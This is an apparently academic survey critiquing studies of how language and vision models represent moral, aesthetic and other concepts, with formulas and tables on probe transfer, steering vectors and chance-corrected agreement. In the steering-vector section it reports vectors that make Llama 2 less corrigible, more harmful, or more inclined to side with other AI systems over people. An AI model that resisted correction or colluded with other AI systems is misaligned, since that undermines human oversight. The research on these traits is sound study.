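In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Fan Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason about everyday moral scenarios in four written steps. For each step, a third model divided 100 points among five ethical theories. Whether an act is right depends on duties in Kantian deontology, on consequences in utilitarianism and on the character the act shows in virtue ethics. In contractualism, it depends on whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind the act, and in contractarianism, on whether self-interested people would have agreed to that principle in a bargain.

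The researchers trained linear probes to predict this mix of theories from a model's internal state at the end of each step. They measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ yᵢ log( yᵢ / ŷᵢ ),

where yᵢ is the share of points that theory i received and ŷᵢ is the share that the probe predicted. A perfect prediction has an error of 0. They then applied the probes trained on each model to the other model.

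| Prediction | Error in Llama | Error in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probe | 0.123 | 0.137 |
| The average mix for that step | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| The other model's probe | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| An equal share for every theory | 0.199 | 0.189 |

With a borrowed probe, the error was 47.6 per cent higher for Llama and 32.5 per cent higher for Qwen than with the model's own probe. In both models, always guessing the average mix would have done better than the borrowed probe. Fan Huang and colleagues conclude that model-specific components dominate the representation of ethical theories.

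The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the researchers don't describe a map between the two models' coordinates. Both models have 8,192 neurons per layer, so a probe trained on one will run on the other, but without a map it would probably fail even if the two geometries were identical. The researchers tried all 81 layers and reported the best result, but searching through layers doesn't correct a difference in coordinates.

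The borrowed probes did slightly better than an equal mix, but this could have happened without partial transfer. A probe adds a constant for each theory, whatever the input. Contractarianism got few points in both models' reasoning, so the constants alone could have produced the advantage.

Fan Huang and colleagues also report that their probes worked best at layer 63 in Llama and layer 17 in Qwen. But many other layers did almost as well, with 26 in Llama and 14 in Qwen coming within 0.005 of the lowest error. Training also failed for the probes on 23 of Qwen's late layers, where a peak like Llama's would have been.

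Repeating the experiment would require shared text as well as a map between the models. Each model processed only its own reasoning, but fitting a map requires both to process the same text. Researchers could give both models the same set of written arguments, fit a rotation on unrelated passages, and then move the probes from one model to the other. Even then, a transferred probe would have little room to succeed, since the models' own probes beat the average mix by only about 22 per cent in Llama and 17 per cent in Qwen.

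### Steering vectors with a fitted map

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted a map between the concept representations of different models. They tested eleven concepts using the chat versions of Llama2-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B. Seven of the concepts describe how an AI system behaves, including corrigibility (willingness to accept correction from people), sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) and refusal. The other four are harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear.

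Each concept had pairs of texts, such as a question with a corrigible answer and the same question with an incorrigible one. For the seven AI behaviours, the steering vector was the average difference between a model's vectors for the two texts in a pair. For the other four concepts, it was the main direction along which those differences varied.

To move a steering vector v from model A to model B, the researchers fitted a linear map T by least squares:

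T = the matrix that minimises ‖ X_A T − X_B ‖,

where X_A and X_B hold the two models' vectors for the same texts, one row per text. They then added a multiple of vT to model B's internal state while it produced its answers. In most tests they fitted T on the texts for the concept they were moving. In a second set of tests they fitted it on the texts for a different concept.

The results below are for Llama 2, with translated vectors from Qwen2.

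| Concept | No steering | Llama 2's own vector | From Qwen2, map fitted on the same concept | From Qwen2, map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 63.8% | 91.2% | 91.4% | 73.6% |
| Sycophancy | 69.2% | 70.1% | 70.0% | 73.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0% | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| Fairness (lower counts as fairer) | 98% | 56% | 64% | 20% |
| Happiness (0–10) | 5.6 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 6.3 |
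| Fear (0–10) | 5.7 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 5.6 |

Corrigibility and sycophancy were measured by the probability the model gave to the answer showing the trait, harmfulness by the share of answers a classifier judged harmful, and happiness and fear by another language model's ratings. Sycophancy hardly changed even with Llama 2's own vector, so the similar result with Qwen2's vector is no evidence of transfer.

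The fairness score is a poor measure of a moral concept. It records how often the words "women" and "female" appeared when the model described a patient with sarcoidosis. Youcheng Huang and colleagues count any fall as an improvement, so 20 per cent scores better than an even split. Qwen2's own fairness vector raised the figure from 44 to 50 per cent, which they count as a failure.

### Why the close match was almost guaranteed

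With a map fitted on the same concept, the translated vectors matched the models' own so closely mainly because of the method. The datasets contain between 128 and 1,000 pairs per concept, so at most 2,000 texts, while each layer in these models has 3,584 or 4,096 neurons. The map therefore had enough freedom to fit every text exactly. Write a₁ and a₀ for model A's vectors for the two texts in a pair, and b₁ and b₀ for model B's. An exact fit means that a₁T = b₁ and a₀T = b₀ for every pair, so

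v_A T = average of (a₁ − a₀)T = average of (b₁ − b₀) = v_B.

The translated vector is then model B's own steering vector. This would be true even if model A's vectors for the texts were random, so a match doesn't show that the models share a concept.

The published figures fit this explanation. Llama 3.1's own hallucination vector slightly lowered the score it was meant to raise, from 33.3 to 32.8 per cent. The vectors translated from Llama 2 and Qwen2 also lowered it, to 32.7 and 33.0 per cent. For the four concepts that use the main direction of variation, the match doesn't have to be exact, but the translated vector is still a weighted sum of the receiving model's own differences.

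The same problem affects a result about model size. Steering a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, with its own harmfulness vector made at most 54 per cent of its answers harmful. The same vector, translated into the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2, made more than 85 per cent of that model's answers harmful. Youcheng Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that small and large models represent concepts alike. But they had fitted the map between the models on the harmfulness texts, so it may mostly have reproduced the larger model's own vector.

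Maps fitted on a different concept are a better test, and their effects were weaker and less consistent. Corrigibility in Llama 2 rose from 63.8 per cent to 73.6 per cent with Qwen2's vector and to 84.0 per cent with Llama 3.1's. These increases are about 36 and 74 per cent of the increase from Llama 2's own vector. Qwen2's harmfulness vector made 94 per cent of Llama 2's answers harmful, but Llama 3.1's made only 36 per cent harmful. Neither fear vector had the intended effect.

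Across the seven AI behaviours, translated vectors moved the probability of the relevant answer in the intended direction in 38 of 42 cases. When the models answered freely and another model rated the answers, translated vectors moved only 26 of 42 scores in the intended direction, while the models' own vectors moved 16 of 21.

These results are some evidence that models arrange value-laden concepts in similar ways, since a map not fitted on corrigibility still carried part of it across. However, the researchers borrowed maps only within each group of concepts, whose texts share a format. For example, the seven AI behaviours all used questions with two possible answers. A map fitted on encyclopedia articles would be a harder test.

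A borrowed map may also bring in the concept it was fitted on. When least squares fits a map to only a few texts, any translated vector is a weighted sum of the receiving model's vectors for those texts. If the texts are about refusal, the translated vector may also push the model towards refusal. This could explain why vectors for AI coordination (siding with other AI systems over people) raised Llama 2's score to 79 and 80 per cent when translated through a borrowed map, while the model's own vector raised it to only 75. Replacing the source model with an untrained network would show how much of the effect comes from the map.

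### Why the two studies do not conflict

Youcheng Huang and colleagues also moved vectors between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 without a map. The two models have layers of the same width, so a vector from one could be added directly to the other. Llama 3.1's corrigibility vector lowered Llama 2's score from 63.8 to 56.0 per cent. Llama 2's vector lowered Llama 3.1's score from 81.6 to 48.1 per cent, about what choosing randomly between two answers would give. Random maps also produced scores near 50 per cent.

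Direct transfer therefore failed in both studies, as expected for separately trained networks. The failure of the probes for ethical theories doesn't show that Llama and Qwen represent these theories differently, and the success of the steering vectors is weaker evidence of similarity than it first appears.

The studies also tested different kinds of distinction. Harmful and harmless answers differ in many ways, so a roughly correct direction may be enough to push a model from one to the other. Contractualism and contractarianism are much more alike, and a small error in the map could mix them up. Even with a map, Llama and Qwen might agree on what separates harmful from harmless answers but not on what separates these two theories.

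Neither study tested a mathematical concept. The steering experiment could easily add some, such as even and odd numbers, using two-answer questions in the same format. If maps fitted on other texts transferred "even" better than "corrigible", this would support the claim that models agree more on mathematics than on values. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the partial transfer of corrigibility is high or low.

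### What moral sentences have in common inside a model

Several other studies examine how moral concepts relate to one another within each model. Most use moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into areas such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Psychologists developed the theory to describe people, and researchers find it convenient because it comes with large sets of labelled examples.

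The overlap that *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* reports among six moral directions in OLMo-2 1B is modest in absolute terms. Their average cosine similarity was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, compared with 0.013 for the non-moral properties. For k directions that are all about equally similar, the main direction they have in common accounts for a share of

[ 1 + (k − 1)c ] / k

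of their variation, where c is the average cosine similarity. With k = 6 and c = 0.26, this is 38 per cent, against 17 per cent for unrelated directions. Most of what distinguishes fairness or loyalty from neutral text is therefore specific to that area.

The common part may reflect moral subject matter or emotional language rather than a direction from bad to good, because the probes learned to tell moral sentences from neutral ones. The method can also create a common direction by itself. The average similarity among six non-moral properties rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure, when the study compared them with one shared set of neutral sentences instead of matching each sentence with its own neutral partner.

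Two related models showed the same pattern. The average was between 0.19 and 0.24 in OLMo-2 7B and between 0.22 and 0.29 in OLMoE, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Care and sanctity formed the most stable pair in both OLMoE and the 1-billion-parameter model. But one institute, Ai2, trained all three models on similar text with the same tokenizer, so these results can't show whether models with different training data would agree.

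The common part appeared early in training. In OLMo-2 1B, the average similarity rose from 0.06 at the start to 0.34 after 5,000 training steps, then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. The model seems to have separated moral from neutral sentences first and then slowly moved the areas of morality further apart.

These finer directions are hard to measure reliably. The study also estimated directions in OLMo-2 7B from 30 short scenarios that psychologists had written and tested. For each area, the new direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the one from the original sentences. With only five scenarios per area, noise probably explains much of the mismatch, and it would also lower any measured similarity between two models.

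### Subject and verdict

*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* compared each virtue with the opposing vice in 23 models. In most of them, authority and subversion pointed in similar directions. This may be because obeying a teacher and defying one are both about authority, and a model can recognise which area of morality a sentence belongs to without clearly separating the good side from the bad.

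In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built a direction for each of five areas of morality in 14 models from the Llama, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Half were base models and half were trained to follow instructions. They tested whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about one area, such as loyalty, lay further along that area's direction than descriptions of breaches of ordinary social norms did.

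All five areas were separable in all seven base models, with gaps of 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations between the two groups of texts. In the typical base model, authority stood out most clearly from mere social norms and loyalty least. This is compatible with the overlap between authority and subversion, because the first comparison tests whether a text is about authority and the second tests which side it takes. Models from different developers may agree fairly well on what a moral sentence is about and less well on the verdict.

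Instruction training changed these directions differently in each model family. It increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B, but reduced it for all five areas in Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues describe this as selective rewiring of an existing structure. Any differences between chat models may therefore come partly from instruction training.

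The survey of 23 models also tested finer distinctions within categories. People regard killing as a more typical case of harm than a slap, so a model that arranged harm as people do would place killing closer than a slap to the average of the most typical harmful acts. For each model and category, the researchers computed the rank correlation between closeness to this average and people's ratings. Even at the best layer, the correlation averaged 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55. Correlations were about 0.10 higher for vices than for virtues.

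That result shows weak agreement with people, which doesn't imply weak agreement between models. Two models could each have a correlation of 0.37 with human ratings and 0.9 with each other. The correlation with human ratings may also be low partly because the researchers kept only entries that a single person had judged. The models clearly differed in how they represented fairness and cheating, which pointed in opposing directions in 19 models and in similar directions in four.

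### Is there a single good–bad direction?

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) argue in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* that models don't reduce ethics to one good–bad dimension. They trained probes on five sets of scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, covering deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and common-sense morality. They then applied each probe to the other four sets within the same model, so they needed no alignment map.

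Probes trained on one set of moral scenarios did not work equally well on the others, which suggests that the sets don't all depend on the same good–bad dimension. In Llama-3.3-70B, the deontology probe classified 67 per cent of the virtue scenarios correctly, but the common-sense probe classified only 51 per cent of the justice scenarios correctly, no better than guessing. The probes often gave wrong answers with high confidence. The pattern also varied between the six models. Virtue differed from the other sets in both the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, while a DeepSeek model did worse on common-sense morality than the others.

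Xu and colleagues later ran checks that weaken this argument. When they rephrased scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions changed a good deal, so the probes depended partly on the benchmark's wording. Each set of scenarios has its own template, so a probe that had learned the template for common-sense questions would fail on justice questions even if the model represented both on one moral scale. Steering along the probes' directions shifted the models' answers between A and B but did not make their ethical judgments more accurate.

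Xu and colleagues maintain that the uneven transfer still accurately describes the models' structure. It probably does describe how these probes behave on these texts, but it doesn't rule out a common good–bad direction. A probe uses whatever best sorts its own training examples, and the common direction may be only a small part of that. The utilitarian scenarios also involve choosing the better of two situations, whereas most of the others involve judging a single case.

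A fairer way to search for a common direction would be to train one probe on four of the sets together, with several phrasings of each scenario, and test it on the fifth. Features specific to one template would then help the probe very little. If the probe worked on the fifth set, the model would have at least some general direction for moral acceptability.

### Coarse agreement with fine disagreement

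These findings suggest that models might share a broad division between good and bad but arrange particular acts differently on each side. Reasonable evidence supports the broad division, including the good–bad direction that Scherbakov and colleagues found in models from three companies. There is less evidence about finer distinctions. The models differ in how they relate fairness to cheating and in how later training changes them, but no study discussed here distinguishes fine disagreement between models from measurement noise.

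An overall similarity score can easily hide the difference. Suppose that the good–bad division accounts for a share c of the variation in similarity between pairs of acts, and that two models agree on it perfectly. Let ρ be the correlation between their remaining, finer differences. If the broad and fine parts are unrelated, the overall correlation between the models is

r = c + (1 − c)ρ.

With c = 0.8, two models that agree on nothing beyond good and bad would still have a correlation of 0.8. Accounting for the broadest division can also reverse a comparison with mathematics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is 0.85 for moral acts and 0.70 for mathematical concepts, and that the broadest division accounts for 0.8 of the variation in morals but only 0.4 in mathematics. Solving for ρ gives 0.25 for morals and 0.50 for mathematics, so the models would agree more on morals overall but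 more on mathematics beyond the broadest division.

To measure the finer part directly, a researcher could remove the good–bad direction from each model. If u is that direction, scaled to length 1, then each vector x becomes

x − (x · u)u,

which leaves everything about the act except its position between good and bad. The researcher would then recompute the neighbour overlap between the models. If it fell to the level expected by chance, the models would have agreed only on the broad division. For a fair comparison, the same procedure should remove the strongest direction from the mathematical concepts, which might be the size of a number.

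Another test would use acts that are all wrong but to different degrees, such as taking a pen from the office, reading a friend's diary and emptying a colleague's savings account. The researcher would rank the acts by their position along each model's good–bad direction, using several phrasings of each act to measure reliability, and then correlate the models' rankings with one another and with people's. If each model's ranking was consistent across phrasings but the correlations between models were low, that would be good evidence that the models disagree about fine moral distinctions.

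Steering could test whether finer moral concepts also have the same effect when transferred between models. A researcher would take a vector for betrayal from one model, translate it through a map fitted on neutral text, steer the second model with it, and measure betrayal, cruelty and cheating in that model's answers. If the models shared only a general idea of badness, the vector would increase all three equally. If it increased betrayal much more than the other vices, and a cheating vector mainly increased cheating, the models would share the finer concepts.

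## Beauty and other aesthetic qualities

Rusnak found that models represent beautiful photographs more similarly than other photographs. This is the strongest published evidence against the claim that models agree less on values. People disagree about beauty at least as openly as about right and wrong, so if that kind of disagreement made models differ, beautiful things should be among those they represent least alike. However, the similarity Rusnak measured may have little to do with beauty.

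### Photographs that people find beautiful

The photographs came from AVA, a collection of more than 250,000 pictures scored by members of an online photography community. Rusnak sorted them into beautiful, ambiguous and unattractive groups. He then measured neighbour overlap between DINOv2-Large and four other vision models. DINOv2 and VICReg learn from pictures alone, while CLIP, MobileCLIP and ChineseCLIP learn to match pictures with captions.

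Overlap was clearly higher for the beautiful photographs than for the other two groups, but Rusnak gives the values only in graphs, so the exact difference is hard to determine. Within a single model, beautiful photographs were also more similar to one another, especially in larger and better models.

Rusnak concludes that beauty has a basis in the physical world and isn't only a social convention. He argues that beautiful things look very different from one another and that a model trained only on pictures has no information about how people use the word "beautiful", so the agreement must come from structure in the pictures. He adds that people concentrate this structure in the data by choosing what to photograph and which pictures to upload. This weakens his argument, because if people prefer certain compositions merely by convention, models trained on their photographs could converge on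 that convention.

A simpler explanation is that highly rated photographs produce more overlap because they are clearer. Kovalenko, Rusnak and colleagues (2026) note in *Projecting Beauty* that photography communities judge exposure, framing and how well the subject stands out. A sharp picture of a lone lighthouse has other lighthouses as its obvious neighbours, but a blurred snapshot of a cluttered table could belong with other tables, with food or with other blurred pictures, and two models could easily differ on which. Consistent with this explanation, *Less is more* (2025) reports that people tend to like images that an artificial vision network processes with less activity.

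Some of Rusnak's controls address this kind of objection. He controlled for the photographs' distance from ImageNet, a standard training collection, compared sets with only one picture per predicted object class, and tested art with Chinese ratings. He also found that a narrower range of subjects raises overlap by itself. These controls deal with subject matter and familiarity more than with focus or exposure. A stricter test would vary the subject and the quality of the photograph independently, using sharp, well-framed pictures of rubbish heaps and poor snapshots of waterfalls. If clarity explains the result, the pictures of rubbish heaps should have the higher overlap.

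Even if the result survived that test, the models could represent beautiful photographs similarly without sharing a representation of beauty. Two models that both place sunsets near other sunsets and portraits near other portraits will have high overlap, even if nothing in their vectors separates beautiful sunsets from dull ones. A better test would be to fit a map between the models on ordinary pictures, then use it to move a beauty probe from one model to the other.

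Rusnak's comparison is also between beautiful and plain pictures, with no mathematical concepts. It shows that models can converge more on something people rate highly, but not that they agree on beauty as much as on numbers.

### Predicting beauty ratings

Many vision models contain enough information to predict which pictures people will find beautiful. Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, used 900 photographs, each with an average beauty rating from 100 to 110 people. They ran the photographs through networks that had never been trained on beauty ratings and left their weights unchanged. For each layer, they fitted a linear regression from the activations to the ratings of 899 photographs and used it to predict the rating of the remaining one, repeating this for every photograph.

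Their score is

explained share = r² / R²,

where r is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. R is the reliability of the average ratings, estimated by comparing two halves of the raters, and was 0.988. Across 18 networks that had learned from pictures alone, the explained share averaged 61 per cent, and the best reached 75 per cent. OpenAI's CLIP models, which also learned from captions, reached 80 to 87 per cent.

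CLIP's training data differ from those of the other networks, so Conwell and colleagues also compared models with the same design, trained on the same 15 million pictures. Adding captions to picture-only training raised the explained share by about 7 percentage points. The researchers also had programs describe each photograph, then predicted its rating from a language model's representation of the description alone. This did worse than using the pictures, explaining 39 per cent in the main test and 60 per cent with the best combination of captioner and language model. Much of what people find beautiful in a photograph is therefore easier to predict from the picture than from a short description of it.

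A later paper, *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 180 networks and confirmed the main result. As a control, it compared the 72 networks trained to recognise objects with untrained copies of themselves, and every trained network predicted ratings better than its copy. This result is therefore due in large part to training, unlike the similarity scores in Usama and Chang's study of reasoning problems.

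However, the researchers fitted a separate regression for each network, which means that the human ratings supplied the common target. One network's regression might rely on open water and another's on the absence of clutter. In the 2025 survey, predictions from the object-recognition networks had an average correlation of 0.746 with the beauty ratings of the same 900 photographs. If two sets of predictions each have a correlation of r with the ratings, their correlation with each other must be at least

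2r² − 1,

which is only 0.11 when r is 0.746. If their errors were unrelated, it would be r², or 0.56. Accurate prediction is therefore compatible with quite weak agreement between two networks. Correlating their predictions directly, after subtracting the human ratings from both, would show whether they share anything about beauty beyond what the regressions taught them.

### How much people agree

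The correlation of 0.746 is close to the agreement among people. In the 2025 survey, a typical person's beauty ratings of the 900 photographs had a correlation of 0.752 with the average of everyone else's. On a second set of 562 images, this figure was 0.461, while the average network reached 0.671 and matched the group better than any single participant did. Averaging over people cancels much of their personal taste, and the regressions were fitted to predict that average, so the higher correlation doesn't make the network a better judge of beauty.

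Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, measured how large that personal part is. They asked 95 young women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. Half rated by their own taste and half by what they thought others would like. The average correlation between two people's ratings was about 0.2 for the art and 0.48 to 0.58 for the faces.

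The low agreement on art did not come mainly from careless answers, because the average correlation between a person's two sessions was 0.71 for art and 0.80 for faces. Leder and colleagues separated the variation that all raters shared from the variation that depended on who was rating which picture. The private share of taste is

private share = V_private / (V_private + V_shared).

When people rated by their own taste, this share was 1.342 / (1.342 + 0.460), or 74 per cent, for abstract art and 36 per cent for faces. A second version, which also counts how generously each person rates overall, gave 79 and 44 per cent. Asking people to judge by others' taste lowered the first version's figures to 68 per cent for art and 27 per cent for faces. People seem to know fairly well which faces others like, but much less well which abstract paintings others like.

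These correlations imply a ceiling for any model that has learned only shared taste. If two people's ratings have a correlation of r on average, the highest correlation such a model can expect with the average of n people is

ceiling = √( n r / (1 + (n − 1) r) ).

The table uses r = 0.20 for abstract art and 0.53, the middle of the range, for faces.

| What the model predicts | Abstract art | Faces |
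|---|---|---|
| One person's ratings | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| The average of five people | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| The average of 100 people | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A model that learned one person's taste could predict that person's ratings better, but it would need many ratings from them. For abstract art, the correlation between sessions is 0.71, so the model's predictions could correlate with the person's ratings at √0.71, or 0.84, at most.

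In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026) found that a model predicted people's average ratings of paintings better than individual ratings. They trained a small network on features from a standard vision model to predict five people's ratings of 477 paintings. Its predictions had correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 with the average of the five, but only 0.26 to 0.40 with a single person's ratings, even when it had trained on that person's ratings. When it trained on the other four people's average instead, the correlations with that person's ratings were 0.20 to 0.39. Bethi and colleagues point out that about 140 paintings per person were too few to learn an individual's taste, and that individual ratings are noisy.

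Agreement also depends on what a picture shows. Vessel and Rubin found that people had consistent individual preferences but agreed little with one another, though they agreed much more about real-world images than abstract ones. Vessel and Rubin attributed this difference to meaning, according to *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns*. Most people have similar associations with a beach, but an abstract pattern reminds each person of something different. *Prediction of beauty and liking ratings for abstract and representational paintings* notes that their abstract images were not artworks, but Leder and colleagues' results suggest that people also agree little about abstract art.

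Expertise doesn't seem to make people agree more about aesthetic qualities. In *Warm, lively, rough?*, people rated artworks on terms common in writing about art, and those who knew more about art agreed no more than the rest. People disagreed on most of the terms, but when they judged whole artworks, they agreed on warm–cold, happy–sad and heavy–light.

None of this limits how closely two models can agree, since both could have learned the average taste expressed on the web. If shared associations also explain agreement between models, models should agree more about landscapes than about abstract paintings. Running several models on the 477 paintings, about half of which are abstract, would test this.

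### Two scorers and one set of outlines

Close agreement between models can also come from how researchers obtain the scores. To score the beauty of individual parts of buildings in three-dimensional scans, Kovalenko and colleagues used two existing programs: NIMA, trained on ratings of AVA photographs, and SAAN, trained on ratings of artworks. For each program, they calculated the share of each kind of building part, such as columns, vaults and floors, that scored above 0.5. The two sets of shares had a correlation of about 0.98.

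NIMA and SAAN each give a single score per picture, so Kovalenko and colleagues first had to cut each view of a building into regions, using Meta's SAM 2. Both programs scored the same regions, whose edges tend to follow changes in material and light. Both also respond strongly to exposure, contrast and texture. Kovalenko and colleagues attribute much of the agreement to the shared regions and the rendering of the views, rather than to beauty.

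On masked crops of AVA photographs, NIMA's scores had rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.38 with people's ratings, depending on the type of mask, while SAAN's correlations were between −0.01 and 0.04. The test favours NIMA, which was trained on AVA. Still, because SAAN's scores barely correlate with people's ratings, shared human taste is unlikely to explain why the two programs agree at 0.98. Studies of language models could misread agreement in a similar way when a single third model scores all the other models' answers.

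Learning from the same human ratings did not make models agree consistently either. Kovalenko and colleagues trained small networks on the features of five vision models to predict AVA ratings, which come from a photography community. Four of the five predicted the ratings of new photographs well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.76. On the scanned buildings, however, their scores for parts such as vaults and staircases did not resemble one another.

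The third method comes closest to testing for a shared concept of beauty. Kovalenko and colleagues used five models that represent pictures and words in a common space, and measured how similar each point of a building was to the phrase "beautiful object". At first the models hardly agreed. The researchers suspected that the names of building parts were interfering, because "decoration" may be closer to "beautiful" than "floor" is, by an amount that varies between models. So they removed the direction for the part's name from each point's vector, using the same kind of subtraction that would remove a good–bad direction from moral concepts.

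| Average correlation between models | Across building parts | Across individual points |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Direction of the part's name removed | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Average vector of the part removed | 0.07 | 0.17 |

As a control, removing the average vector instead helped much less. After the main correction, the four models that could recognise building parts had correlations of 0.31 to 0.73 with one another. The fifth model, which could not recognise them, remained an outlier. Shared regions can't explain all of this agreement, because two of the four models don't need SAM 2 and still had a correlation of 0.42 with each other.

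The correction itself may have created some of the agreement. The correction depends on how close each part's name is to "beautiful object" in a model's text representations, and this closeness could be similar across models because they learned from similar captions. Repeating the test with an unrelated phrase, such as "expensive object" or "Tuesday", would show how much of the gain is specific to beauty.

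Nobody has yet rated these buildings for beauty, so the remaining agreement may not match human taste. The correlations between the three methods' results were also near zero from point to point. Kovalenko and colleagues observe that the models largely agreed on where a building divides into areas, but not on which areas to favour. The same pattern may exist for moral concepts.

### Rankings of K-pop songs and videos

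In *Understanding Machine Taste*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared models' choices rather than their representations. They collected 373 songs and 278 music videos by 14 K-pop girl groups. Audio models picked the better of two songs by the same group, and video models did the same with two silent videos. Models judged each pair five times in each order, and the number of wins determined where a song or video placed in a model's ranking.

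Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all models produce the same ranking. W is hard to compare between the two media, because six versions of audio models took part but 28 versions of video models, and the value expected by chance is 1/m for m models. The average correlation between two models is easier to compare:

average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1).

| | Songs | Videos |
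|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W, lowest to highest group | 0.14–0.43 | 0.47–0.77 |
| W expected by chance | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Average correlation between two models | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The video models agreed fairly well, including models from different developers. Some of the agreement comes from counting closely related models separately, since many of the 28 are different sizes of one model or the same model with and without written reasoning. The models' joint rankings correlated positively with early YouTube views for the three groups that Wang and colleagues checked, from 0.36 for IVE to 0.66 for aespa. Only the aespa correlation was significant after correction for multiple tests.

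The audio models often disagreed completely. One ranked aespa's "Hold On Tight" second out of 30 songs, and two others ranked it last. Even the two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, one of which reasons before answering, had an average correlation of −0.09. This could reflect different standards, or the models may be poor at comparing songs. The five repeats of each comparison could help separate these explanations, because a model that often changes its answer has no stable ranking for another model to agree with.

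Rankings by sound were almost unrelated to rankings by picture. Across all pairs of an audio and a video model, the average correlation was 0.06 and the highest was 0.29. When Wang and colleagues combined the models in each medium into one ranking per group, only TWICE showed a significant correlation between sound and picture (0.475, p = 0.007). That result would not be significant after the usual correction for testing 14 groups, which lowers the threshold to 0.05/14, or about 0.004. TWICE's "YES or YES" ranked first by sound but twentieth by picture.

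This doesn't show that the models lack a common standard of beauty. The instructions told the audio models to judge melody, vocals and production, and the video models to judge choreography, camera work and styling. A good song can have a dull video, so a person following the same instructions might rank the songs and their videos just as differently. A more informative test would use a quality that both media can express, such as how happy or sad they are, which is one of the few effects of artworks on which people agree. If audio and video models still disagreed about which songs were happier, the instructions would no longer be an obvious explanation.

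## Agreement in moral and social judgments

Language models' answers to moral questions are more alike than public disagreement would suggest. In two studies from 2026, any two leading models gave the same verdict on about 90 per cent of questions. That figure alone can't show whether models agree more on mathematics or on morals, because even unrelated models will often give the same answer.

### Why raw agreement misleads

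Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each answer 95 per cent of a set of two-choice mathematics questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 per cent, of the questions and both are wrong on another 0.25 per cent. With only two options, two wrong answers are the same answer, so the models agree 90.5 per cent of the time by chance. The usual correction is

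corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Suppose that two models would agree on 90.5 per cent of mathematics questions by chance. If they actually agree on 92 per cent, their score corrected for chance is 0.015/0.095, or about 0.16. Now suppose that two models each call 60 per cent of acts permissible. They would agree on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 per cent, by chance. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, the corrected score is 0.28/0.48, or about 0.58. In these examples, corrected agreement is higher on morals than on mathematics, even though raw agreement is lower.

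However, the calculation for mathematics removes all the agreement that comes from both models being right, while the one for morals removes only the agreement that comes from both models often saying "permissible". If the mathematics questions were statements to mark true or false, and each model answered "true" half the time, the method used for morals would put chance agreement at 50 per cent. The same 92 per cent agreement would then give a corrected score of 0.84.

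| Invented example | Observed | Expected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, allowing for accuracy | 92% | 90.5% | 0.16 |
| Mathematics, allowing for how often each model says "true" | 92% | 50% | 0.84 |
| Morals, allowing for how often each model says "permissible" | 80% | 52% | 0.58 |

The fair way to test whether models agree more on mathematics is to compare 0.84 with 0.58. The 0.16 figure measures whether the models make the same mistakes, and it has no exact counterpart for moral judgments because they have no agreed answer key.

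In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed the correction for accuracy into a measure called CAPA, which also uses the probability that a model gives to each option. Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities:

observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o),

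where the sum runs over the options o. Expected agreement is

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(k − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. The last factor is the chance that two wrong answers coincide when all wrong options are equally tempting.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, this held in all 14 subjects, from mathematics to law. The trend therefore isn't limited to formal subjects, but every question had a correct answer, so the result doesn't extend to values.

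### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies.

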